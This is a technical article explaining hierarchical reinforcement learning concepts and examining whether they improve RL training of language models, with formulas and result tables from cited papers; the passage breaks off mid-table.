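# Hierarchical reinforcement learning ideas in language model alignment

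## What is hierarchical reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts toward the behaviour that scored well. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent makes decisions on several time scales. For example, a household robot told to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet could choose every small movement separately, or it could first decide to wash the cup, carry that out over many movements, and then decide what to do next. Treating a sequence of small actions as one decision is called temporal abstraction, and AI researchers have worked on it since at least the early 1970s.

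Developers use reinforcement learning to make language models follow instructions, solve problems and behave as people intend. Long after hierarchical reinforcement learning was developed, researchers borrowed four of its ideas for this purpose: options, subgoals, manager-worker structures and curricula. All four had fairly exact meanings before anyone applied them to text.

### The basic vocabulary

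The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state (where the robot stands, where the cup is, whether the cup is dirty) and takes an action (roll forward, close the gripper, turn the tap). The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

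An episode is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the point where the attempt is scored. Suppose the cup task takes 200 actions and the only reward is a 1 at the very end if a clean cup stands in the cabinet. That is an outcome reward. The return is the total reward from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, write it as

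$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} R_{i+1}$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot's final reward of 1 is worth only about 0.135 at the first of its 200 actions.

The value of a state, $v_\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. The value of an action, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. The difference between them is the advantage, $A(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$. Suppose the robot stands at the sink with the cup and succeeds 60% of the time from there. If turning on the tap raises that to 70%, that action has an advantage of 0.1 (leaving discounting aside), while dropping the cup has a large negative advantage. The agent isn't given these values, so many methods train a critic to estimate the reward still to come.

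Advantages matter because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. A single reward of 1 after 200 actions does not show which action rescued the attempt or which forty wasted time.

### How developers train a language model further

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, using two main sources of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes both in detail. The older source is human preference. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those comparisons, and its score on a new answer serves as the reward. The newer source is a program that checks whether the final answer to a maths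 problem is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests.

The standard setup for aligning language models with reinforcement learning differs from the robot's. As Lambert describes it, one prompt and one completion make up the entire episode, the completion does not affect the next prompt, the reward covers the whole response, and there is usually no discounting. A model that writes instructions for cleaning a cup, which a grader scores once, is doing single-response generation. A model that operates a simulated kitchen through text commands, and reads what happened after each one, is a multi-turn agent. The robot's situation is much closer to the multi-turn agent's, because the kitchen responds to the model's actions and can change in ways the model did not predict.

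The work described below mostly uses two algorithms. The first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic is usually another copy of the language model, and it predicts the return at every token. PPO computes each token's advantage by subtracting the critic's prediction from the return the response actually earned. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also clips the update, setting a token's gradient to zero once the token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set ratio.

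Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the critic. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With an outcome reward, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a comma gets as much credit as the decisive step. Computing advantages this way saves memory and avoids the difficulty of training a good critic, but it assigns credit very coarsely within each answer.

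Both algorithms usually come with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left\{ r \right\} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. The reward at best approximates what people want, and without a restraint like this, training tends to produce a policy that exploits its flaws.

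PPO and GRPO in this form are flat methods, with one time scale and no explicit higher level.

### Options

The most widely used formalism for a higher level is the option, a temporally extended action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined it as a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi$ picks the actions while the option runs. The termination function $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option ends in state $s$. For the robot, the option "wash the cup" could start whenever the cup is in the gripper and the sink is within reach, follow a policy for using the tap and sponge and rinsing the cup, and end when the cup is clean.

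A second policy $\mu$, one level up, chooses among options. In the simplest arrangement, called call-and-return, $\mu$ picks an option, the option runs until it terminates, and $\mu$ picks again. An ordinary action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so $\mu$ can choose between single actions and longer options.

Seen from the higher level, each decision now takes a variable amount of time. That makes the process semi-Markov, and Sutton and colleagues state the result compactly: a Markov decision process plus a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process. The value of starting option $o$ in state $s$ is

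$$Q^{\mu}(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left\{ r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k} V^{\mu}(s_{t+k}) \right\}$$

where $k$ is the number of steps the option happens to last and $V^{\mu}$ is the value of a state when $\mu$ does the choosing. The first terms are the rewards along the way. The last term is the value of wherever the option ends, discounted by $k$ steps at once. If washing takes 60 steps, earns nothing by itself, and leaves the robot in a state worth 0.5, then starting to wash is worth $0.99^{60} \times 0.5$, or about 0.27. A learning algorithm can update this number once per option. With five options in place of 200 movements (find the cup, pick it up, wash it, carry it, put it away), news of the final reward has five links to travel back along.

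A hierarchy speeds up planning to the extent that its options fit the task. Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways, using hand-written options that each led to one hallway. When the goal was a hallway, two rounds of planning with these options gave every state an accurate value, while planning with single steps extended the accurate region by one cell per round. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the problem because none of them stopped there, so the planner also needed single steps.

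An agent can also stop an option before it ends. If the tap turns out to be dry halfway through, the robot can compare the value of continuing, $Q^{\mu}(s,o)$, with the value of choosing again, $V^{\mu}(s)$, and switch when the second is larger. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting options this way does not make the agent's behaviour worse.

### Subgoals

A subgoal is an intermediate objective that guides several actions before the next subgoal replaces it. Unlike an option, it must have a purpose that someone can state. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes the goal as an extra input, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, and each goal $g$ has its own reward function. For example, the reward might be 1 when the cup is clean, regardless of what happens later. One network can then be used for many goals and apply what it learned from "the cup is clean" to "the plate is clean".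 The goal can be a target state, a vector of numbers or, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, a phrase in ordinary language.

Goal-conditioning also allows a technique called hindsight relabelling. Suppose the robot fails to reach the cabinet and leaves the cup on a shelf. The episode earns no reward under the goal "cup in cabinet", but the training algorithm can store it a second time under the goal "cup on shelf", as a successful demonstration.

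### Managers and workers

The feudal approach is older than the options formalism. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) built a hierarchy in which managers set tasks for sub-managers, which learned to carry them out, and the lowest level acted in the environment. In a simple maze, their system explored more efficiently than standard flat Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state directly.

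Two rules define the arrangement. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for doing as it was told, whether or not the result serves the levels above. If the manager sets "cup in the sink" when the cup was already clean, the worker still earns its full reward for complying, and the poor choice lowers the manager's own reward. In the words of *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, the lower level "should just learn to obey". Under information hiding, a manager receives a coarse description of the situation, without the details the worker handles. The robot's manager might receive the room and the state of the cup, but not the angle of the gripper.

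The worker doesn't need information about what its task is for. The option framework differs in that it doesn't specify where an option's reward comes from, so an option's policy can train on the reward for the whole task.

Later systems kept the division between manager and worker but changed the form of the goals. In FeUdal Networks, a 2017 design that Klissarov and colleagues review, the manager sets each goal as a direction in the network's learned representation of the state, rather than in a form people can read. The worker earns reward according to how closely the state then moves in that direction.

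When the manager and worker train at the same time, the same instruction from the manager leads to different results as the worker learns, so the manager's old experience becomes outdated. One well-known remedy rewrites the goals in old data to match what the current worker would do. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) summarises a proof by Carvalho, Melo and Santos that Q-learning still converges to the correct solution at every level, because the manager's environment stabilises as the worker does. The proof concerns behaviour in the limit and leaves open how long a large neural network would take to get close to it.

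### Curricula

A curriculum is a deliberate order of training tasks or starting points, usually from easier to harder. The robot's trainer might begin with a clean cup in front of an open cabinet, then start episodes at the sink, and later put a dirty cup in another room. Each new starting point leads to a situation the robot can already handle.

Some methods choose the order automatically by measuring learning progress. For each goal $g$ they compute

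$$\mathrm{LP}_g = V_{\pi_t,\,g} - V_{\pi_{t-i},\,g}$$

which is how much the agent's performance on that goal has changed over the last $i$ updates, and they practise more often the goals where it is changing fastest. Goals that the agent has mastered and goals that are hopeless both show no progress, so both drop out.

Klissarov and colleagues reasonably treat a curriculum's rule for picking the next goal as a kind of high-level policy, but this rule operates on the training process. The trained agent can be entirely flat when it acts, with no options or subgoals, so curricula are the easiest of the four ideas to apply to a new kind of model.

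### When learned options collapse

In the four rooms, people wrote the options by hand. The obvious next step was to learn them. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, did so from the task reward alone, without subgoals or extra rewards: a designer specifies only how many options there should be. Their method adjusts each option's termination function along

$$-\frac{\partial \beta(s',o)}{\partial \vartheta}\, A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$$

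summed over the states $s'$ in which the agent arrives while running option $o$, with $\vartheta$ standing for the parameters of the termination function. If the current option is worth more than a fresh choice, the advantage is positive and the option becomes less likely to stop there. If it is worth less, stopping becomes more likely. The rule remains in use: *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies it to networks that route each input through only some of their parts.

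Bacon and colleagues reported that, when this rule is used on its own, options shrink toward a length of one step during training. The reason is clearest when the higher level always picks the best option available. Then $V(s')$ is the maximum of the option values, so the advantage of the current option is never positive. The rule therefore never makes an option more likely to continue, and it makes the option more likely to stop whenever another looks slightly better. The robot ends up choosing "wash the cup", scrubbing once, and choosing again. It may still behave well, since single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, but it no longer uses a hierarchy of longer behaviors.

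The first fix, from Bacon and colleagues, was to add 0.01 to the advantage so that an option nearly as good as the best one keeps running. With this change and eight options, their system beat the original deep Q-network, which is not hierarchical, on three of four Atari games. This is at most suggestive evidence that options help, because the two systems also differ in other ways.

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) then justified the constant as a cost of computation. An ordinary decision process ignores the computation that real agents use for each choice, so it gives no reason to prefer long options. The paper therefore adds a deliberation cost $\eta$ for every switch. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, its average cost per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about $0.11\,\eta$ for an option that continues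 with probability 0.9, compared with $\eta$ for one that always stops after one step. The cost appears in the termination rule as $A + \eta$, the same margin as before. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets this margin as how much better a new option must be before it replaces the current one.

The opposite failure is also common. Klissarov and colleagues describe training runs in which a single option controls every episode from start to finish, which makes it equivalent to a flat policy. Setting the cost $\eta$ too high would be enough to cause this, since $A + \eta$ is then positive everywhere and every option learns never to stop. The right value of $\eta$ differs between environments and nobody has a general way to set it, so Klissarov and colleagues still list the problem as open. Other researchers have avoided the problem by fixing the length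 of options in advance, or by training options to end in predictable states.

All of these remedies add something from outside the task reward: a margin, a penalty, a clock or a preference about endpoints. The task reward does not favour a hierarchy over a flat policy that does equally well, so training on that reward alone does not guarantee that a hierarchy will persist. The same problem arises when language agents learn to set subgoals.

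### Why hierarchical methods stayed small

Training for flat agents scaled up, but training for hierarchical agents mostly did not. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and Rabbat, 2025) reports that researchers routinely trained flat agents on billions of samples and hierarchical agents on millions, a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Part of the cause is engineering. Graphics processors are fast when they perform the same operation on many examples at once. This suits a flat agent, because a thousand copies of it can run a thousand kitchens with one policy and one reward function. In a hierarchical system, one copy may be washing while another is carrying and the higher level of a third is choosing what to do next. Each of these has its own policy and reward, so the network's computations and the sums of rewards don't fit into a single batch. The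 earlier hierarchical methods that Henaff and colleagues discuss processed one trajectory at a time.

The researchers' solution was to put every level into a single network, with an extra input that indicates which policy it should act as, and to use masks to separate the rewards afterwards. The higher level also picks how long each option runs, from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps, which avoids the termination problem. The system ran at least 25 times faster than three earlier hierarchical methods and only modestly slower than a flat agent. Trained for tens of billions of steps on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, it clearly outperformed flat agents. This is the best evidence so far that hierarchy can help at scale. However, the researchers supplied the reward function for each option themselves, so the experiment shows that a hierarchy with sensible options scales but doesn't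 show that an agent can find those options itself.

The difficulty of finding hierarchies is the other reason the field stayed small. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat agent. A hierarchy is worthwhile only if the agent reuses its parts across many tasks or can get them from another source with little effort. Henaff and colleagues make a related complaint about option-critic, which they think helps mainly with transfer to new tasks rather than clearly improving performance on the original one. A flat method was usually the sensible choice for someone with a single task and plenty of computing power.

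A language model pretrained on many descriptions of housework can produce "wash the cup" as a step before any reinforcement learning begins. Klissarov and colleagues count such prior knowledge among the main ways to make useful subtasks easier to discover.

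## Which reasons for hierarchy apply to writing a single response?

Pretraining makes subtasks easy to find, but finding them is useful only if dividing the task helps. Several of the standard arguments for hierarchy depend on difficulties that a robot faces when cleaning a cup but a language model does not face when solving a maths problem in one response.

### One response, described in two ways

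Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out the usual token-level description. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token $y_t$, and the next state is the same text with that token on the end:

$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t})$$

A 500-token solution requires 500 decisions, each a choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 128,000 tokens, and the reward is usually zero until the last token. Without discounting, the return at every token includes that final reward in full.

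In the response-level description, the whole response is one action. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine: the prompt is the context, and each possible text is a lever. The chain rule of probability connects the two descriptions:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Developers often mix the bandit and token-level descriptions. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard recipe fits a reward model to comparisons of whole responses, as in a bandit, and PPO then trains a critic and updates the policy token by token. The paper focuses on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO began as a bandit method, but the paper derives it again at the token level, where $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as a score for each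 token. The choice of description therefore doesn't determine how finely a method can assign credit.

### What is unusual about text

In the token-level problem, the current state and action determine the next state. A robot's gripper can slip, but a token the model chooses is always added to the text, so all the randomness is in the policy.

The model also receives no new information from a sensor or a person while it writes a response. It may detect halfway through a calculation that its approach fails, but only by writing out the calculation.

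Text generation can also be restarted from any point in a response. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) relies on this. A partial response is a complete record of the state, so a model given the first 200 tokens can continue from there any number of times. Most reinforcement learning environments only allow a restart from the beginning. Go and chess are exceptions, and the programs that mastered them made heavy use of restarts from intermediate positions.

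The last difference is that a robot's policy often begins as random movement, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a policy that already writes sensible text. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this makes much of PPO unnecessary, because the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step. In their experiments, PPO performed steadily worse the more it relied on its critic's predictions instead of the reward the response actually earned. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. REINFORCE, the most basic policy gradient method, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets. The tasks were dialogue and summarization with rewards from human preferences, so the results may not apply to long mathematical solutions.

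### Where the benefit came from in robot tasks

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) took apart the case for hierarchy experimentally in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push a block. Hierarchical agents did well on them and flat agents made almost no progress. In the best hierarchical system, the higher level chose a target position every ten steps and the lower level learned to reach it. The researchers tested four explanations for its success:

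- **Longer steps in training.** The higher level makes fewer decisions per episode, so rewards reach early decisions sooner.
- **Longer steps in exploration.** The robot keeps trying one thing for a while instead of jittering.
- **Meaningful actions in training.** It is easier to learn the value of "move two metres left" than of a set of joint torques.
- **Meaningful actions in exploration.** Random target positions take the robot somewhere, and random torques mostly don't.

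One experiment separated hierarchy's effect on training from its effect on exploration by training a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow agent learned from 70% its own experience and 30% the hierarchical agent's. If hierarchy made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have lagged behind even with good experience to learn from. It roughly matched the hierarchical agent on three tasks and did slightly worse on the fourth. It needed multi-step returns, which add up several steps of real reward before relying on the critic's estimate, but any flat agent can use those.

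The researchers then built two agents without a higher-level policy. Explore & Exploit has one flat policy that pursues the task and another that heads for random goals, and it switches randomly between them every few steps. Switching Ensemble has five flat policies, all trained on the task, and picks one at random to act for several steps at a time. Each of these agents matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Keeping the same policy in control for several steps almost always worked better than switching at every step.

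So most of the benefit came from exploration, and the agents could get it without a hierarchy. Using separate networks for separate policies also helped, both in the hierarchical system and in the systems it was compared with. The study covered one kind of robot and high-level decisions of fixed length, and it did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks.

### The claimed benefits, one by one

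**Exploration.** Random noise in a robot's joints tends to cancel out, so a robot explores better when a hierarchy keeps it on one course of action for many steps. In a language model, by contrast, a sampled phrase such as "we argue by induction" stays in the context and shapes the next several hundred tokens, so one random choice can set the direction of a whole solution. Sampling without a hierarchy therefore already gives a language model some of the sustained, meaningful exploration that a robot gets from one.

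It doesn't make exploration easy, though. As Yang and colleagues note, the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning. If each step is right 90% of the time, a 10-step solution succeeds about 35% of the time and a 50-step solution about 0.5%. Raising the sampling temperature flattens the model's probabilities, which varies the wording but doesn't target different approaches. The strong starting policy can also make exploration harder, because eight samples may all express the same wrong idea in different words. A higher level that picked distinct approaches before the model started writing could help, and this seems to be the best remaining argument for hierarchy in a single response. But the robot experiments are a reason to try flat alternatives first, such as branching from a saved prefix.

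Options make credit assignment easier for a value-learning robot because the final reward has to propagate back through fewer steps. That advantage mostly disappears in the standard language model setup, because GRPO credits every token in the same update and the reward doesn't have to propagate back step by step.

The remaining problem is noise. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that if a response's reward is the sum of unknown rewards for its tokens, the total alone is enough for an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy, because undeserved credit averages out only over many samples.

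One direct remedy is to restore a prefix and sample continuations from it. Kazemnejad and colleagues had the model continue nine times from the start of each step in a solution and used the average reward as the value of that point. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine after it, the step has an advantage of about 0.56. Most steps had little or no advantage. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the method reached PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the gradient steps and a third of the time, even though each iteration took up to five times as long. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO needed 2.8 times as many gradient steps and about 1.5 times as much time to reach the same accuracy.

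This is good evidence that finer credit assignment matters on maths problems, but not that a hierarchy of policies is useful. The method treats each reasoning step as a segment and gives all its tokens the same advantage, without using a higher-level policy to choose anything.

**Reuse of skills.** Klissarov and colleagues compare an option to a piece of code that a researcher writes for one project and reuses in the next. A language model can already reuse skills in a similar way because it uses one set of parameters for every problem, so whatever lets it factor a quadratic in one solution is available in another. A separate library of skills would help only if it made them easier to find or combine than the ordinary context does. It might, but the claim needs stronger evidence here than in robotics, where a flat agent may have to learn to open a door from scratch.

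**Planning.** When a robot predicts the results of its actions one small step at a time, its errors accumulate. Klissarov and colleagues list making fewer, longer predictions as one advantage of temporal abstraction. In text, the next state can be predicted exactly, so these errors don't arise, but it is still uncertain whether a given prefix will lead to a good answer.

Larger units can still make a search over possible texts manageable. With five candidates at each step, a search over ten reasoning steps has about ten million paths before pruning, while for a search over 500 tokens the number of paths has 350 digits. Rafailov and colleagues found that even a simple beam search, which extends several promising partial texts in parallel, improved a DPO-trained model. Their search worked on tokens, so the result is stronger evidence for searching in general than for searching over longer units.

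### Why grouping tokens changes nothing by itself

Suppose a training method divides a response into $K$ chunks, $c_1, \dots, c_K$, and treats each chunk as one action. The probability of a chunk is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(c_k \mid x, c_{<k}) = \sum_{t \in c_k} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For example, if a chunk has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the chunk has probability 0.36. The logarithm of 0.36 is about −1.02, which is also the sum of the three tokens' log probabilities.

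A policy gradient update multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by that action's advantage. If every chunk has the same advantage $A$, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} A\, \nabla \log \pi(c_k \mid x, c_{<k}) = A \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t \in c_k} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = A \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The last expression doesn't contain $K$. One chunk, ten chunks and 500 single tokens all produce the same update. The only conditions are that the advantage is the same throughout, that nothing clips the update, and that the method does not reweight the chunks. (If it averages over the tokens in each chunk and then over chunks, tokens in short chunks count for more.)

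Mao, Dong and Dou (2025), in *GPG*, prove a general form of the policy gradient for segments of any length, from a single token to the whole response. They present this flexibility as the theorem's main benefit, but it also means that the choice of segments makes no difference when all the segments in a response share the same advantage. When they trained tool-using models, they also generated extra continuations from the segment boundaries and gave each token the average advantage of all the attempts that shared the text before it. Grouping tokens into segments therefore cannot by itself explain the rise in their average score over ten benchmarks, from 56.5 with GRPO to 58.3 for one 7-billion-parameter model, and from 51.1 to 55.3 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

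A hierarchy can change training in four ways. It can give different chunks different advantages, as the step-by-step rollouts above do. It can train the critic to predict values only at chunk boundaries, which leaves fewer predictions to learn. It can change exploration, for instance by sampling several plans and one solution for each, and it can change the clipping.

Clipping depends on the ratio of an action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. The ratio for a chunk is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose a method clips ratios outside the range 0.9 to 1.1, and twenty tokens in a good response have each become 2% more likely. Each token has a ratio of 1.02, which is within the range. But if the method treats the twenty tokens as one chunk, their ratio is $1.02^{20}$, or about 1.49, and the method stops updating any of them.

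Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain when this difference is negligible. If each token's ratio is $1 + \delta_t$, then

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

for small changes, and the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the response-level one. In the example, the approximation gives 1.40 instead of 1.49. When the model has just produced the responses, all the ratios are 1, apart from small numerical differences between the sampling and training software, and the two gradients agree. They drift apart when developers reuse a batch for several updates. So a claim that larger actions stabilize training needs to specify how stale the data was, a detail that matters again when researchers train on macro-actions, or groups of tokens treated as one action.

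### Is this still reinforcement learning?

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that two assumptions in the usual setup together turn the sequential problem into a bandit and reduce GRPO to a form of filtered supervised training. The assumptions are that the state is only the sequence of past actions and that the final reward is spread evenly over all the tokens. In filtered supervised training, the model writes answers, a checker sorts them, and the developer trains the model to imitate the good ones.

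They start from the GRPO objective and remove the penalty for drifting from the reference model, on the grounds that it has little effect. They then assume that the probability ratios stay within the clipping range. With a reward of 1 or 0, all the correct answers to a question have the same positive advantage, and all the wrong answers have the same negative one. The update therefore raises the likelihood of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, with weights that depend only on each answer's length and the success rate.

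The researchers compared GRPO with simpler versions that give correct and wrong answers equal weight. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems that two small Qwen models solved.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model | Countdown, 0.5B model | Countdown, 1.5B model |
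|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.87 | 78.24 | 37.73 | 71.43 |
| Correct answers only | 51.71 | 74.98 | 44.01 | 53.57 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.27 | 76.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct and wrong answers | 55.72 | 76.37 | 37.86 | 65.89 |

The version with both kinds of answer scores close to GRPO in three columns and 5.5 points below it in the last. This supports the narrower claim that GRPO's exact weights matter little on easy problems.

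Spreading credit evenly also makes the penalty per token smaller in longer wrong answers. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 1,000 tokens long. Samineni and colleagues found that wrong answers on Countdown grew much longer during training with GRPO and with the simpler version that used wrong answers, but not when the model trained only on correct answers. Dividing by length may therefore explain some of the growth in response length that others had read as a sign of better reasoning.

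The word "supervised" is the weakest part of the argument. Ordinary supervised training only imitates good examples. A method that samples from the current model, scores the results, and makes the bad ones less likely is close to REINFORCE with advantages of plus and minus one. The negative examples also seem to matter. On Countdown, the larger model lost 12 points without them, although the smaller model did better without them. Ahmadian and colleagues similarly found that scoring each sample against the average of the others consistently beat training only on the top-ranked sample.

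Spreading credit evenly over a response is also a choice, which text does not require. A deterministic maze is still a sequential problem, and an agent can learn which turn was the mistake. In language models, PPO's critic is supposed to provide this kind of information. In the comparison by Samineni and colleagues, however, PPO did no better than GRPO, scoring 81.9% against 82.4% on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter model, while the simpler method with both kinds of answer reached 83.7%. This is probably because the critics are poor. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's critic could pick the best of five possible next steps, and for most of training it performed near chance. Zheng and colleagues left critics out because they doubted that anyone could build reliable ones in a general way, and *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) describes them as a known source of instability and bias.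 Accurate values from repeated continuations did improve training, so the bandit description fits current practice better than it fits the underlying problem.

Tool use breaks the other assumption, because the model's context then includes text it did not write, such as search results, and feeding the transcript back in does not undo actions such as sending an email. The chunking identity still holds for the tokens the model writes, because the tool's behaviour does not depend on the model's parameters and so drops out of the gradient. But the model can no longer settle on a whole response in advance. After a failed search, it has information it could not have worked out from the prompt and a good reason to choose a new subgoal.

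## Does treating groups of tokens as one action improve training?

*MA-RLHF* (2024), by Chai, Sun and colleagues at Baidu, is the most literal attempt to bring options into preference training. They start from the definition of an option, call a run of consecutive tokens a macro action, and train with PPO as though the model had chosen the whole run at once. Grouping tokens doesn't change the update when every group has the same advantage, so any improvement must come from how the method computes advantages or clips updates.

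### How MA-RLHF works

The model writes its response one token at a time, as usual, and a rule then cuts the finished text into chunks. Chai and colleagues tried three kinds of rule:

- Every chunk has the same number of tokens, usually five or ten. (A variant shuffles lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 10.)
- A parser works out the grammatical structure of the response, and each chunk is a short phrase.
- A chunk continues for as long as each new token lowers the text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model.

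The critic still predicts a value at every token, but the method averages the predictions within a chunk. If the critic predicts 0.50, 0.54, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.48 over five tokens, the chunk's value is 0.50. The method then computes one advantage for the chunk and applies it to all five tokens. The paper's equations also clip the probability ratio of the whole chunk, but the code in its appendix clips each token's ratio separately, so in the code the chunks affect only the critic and the advantages.

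Chai and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary PPO on Google's Gemma models. In the table, scores for the first three tasks come from a reward model, and the code score is the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Task | Model size | Ordinary PPO | PPO with macro actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 2B | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| Summarization | 7B | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| Dialogue | 2B | 1.31 | 1.55 |
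| Dialogue | 7B | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Question answering | 2B | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Question answering | 7B | −0.61 | −0.56 |
| Code | 2B | 4.92 | 5.45 |
| Code | 7B | 6.98 | 9.48 |

The paper also reports reward score gains of up to 68%, but these percentages mean little because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The human judgments are more informative, though they cover only 50 comparisons per task. People preferred the macro-action summaries 74% of the time for the 2B model and 69% for the 7B model. For dialogue, the figures were 52% and 56%, which are too close to 50% to support a firm conclusion from so few comparisons.

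Training was also faster. On summarization, the 2B model needed 1,700 steps to match the reward that ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. On dialogue, the 7B model needed 2,600 steps instead of 5,400. The method also beat PPO on summarization with a 27B Gemma model and a 3B Llama model.

Where the text was split into chunks made little difference. On summarization with the 2B model, five-token chunks scored 1.40, phrases 1.37 and perplexity-based chunks 1.27, all well above PPO's 0.83. Phrases did slightly better than fixed-length chunks on dialogue and code. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on the chunks being meaningful units, since cutting every five tokens can split a word and still gives most of it.

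### How much does a shorter chain help?

Chai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shorter distance between actions and reward. Distance matters in PPO because of generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the changes in the critic's prediction after an action and gives later changes less weight. Without discounting, the formula is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^{l}\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

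where $r_t$ is the reward, $V$ is the critic's prediction and $\lambda$, the decay factor, lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $d$ decisions later enters with weight $\lambda^d$. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, and MA-RLHF uses the same value.

If a reward is 500 tokens away and each token is a decision, its weight is $0.95^{500}$, or about 7 in a trillion. Five-token chunks reduce the number of decisions to 100, so the weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, which is about 800 million times larger. The first three rows below use the average length of the preferred or correct responses in the MA-RLHF training data.

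| Tokens before the reward | Single tokens, λ = 0.95 | Five-token chunks, λ = 0.95 | Either, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (summary) | 0.17 | 0.70 | 1 |
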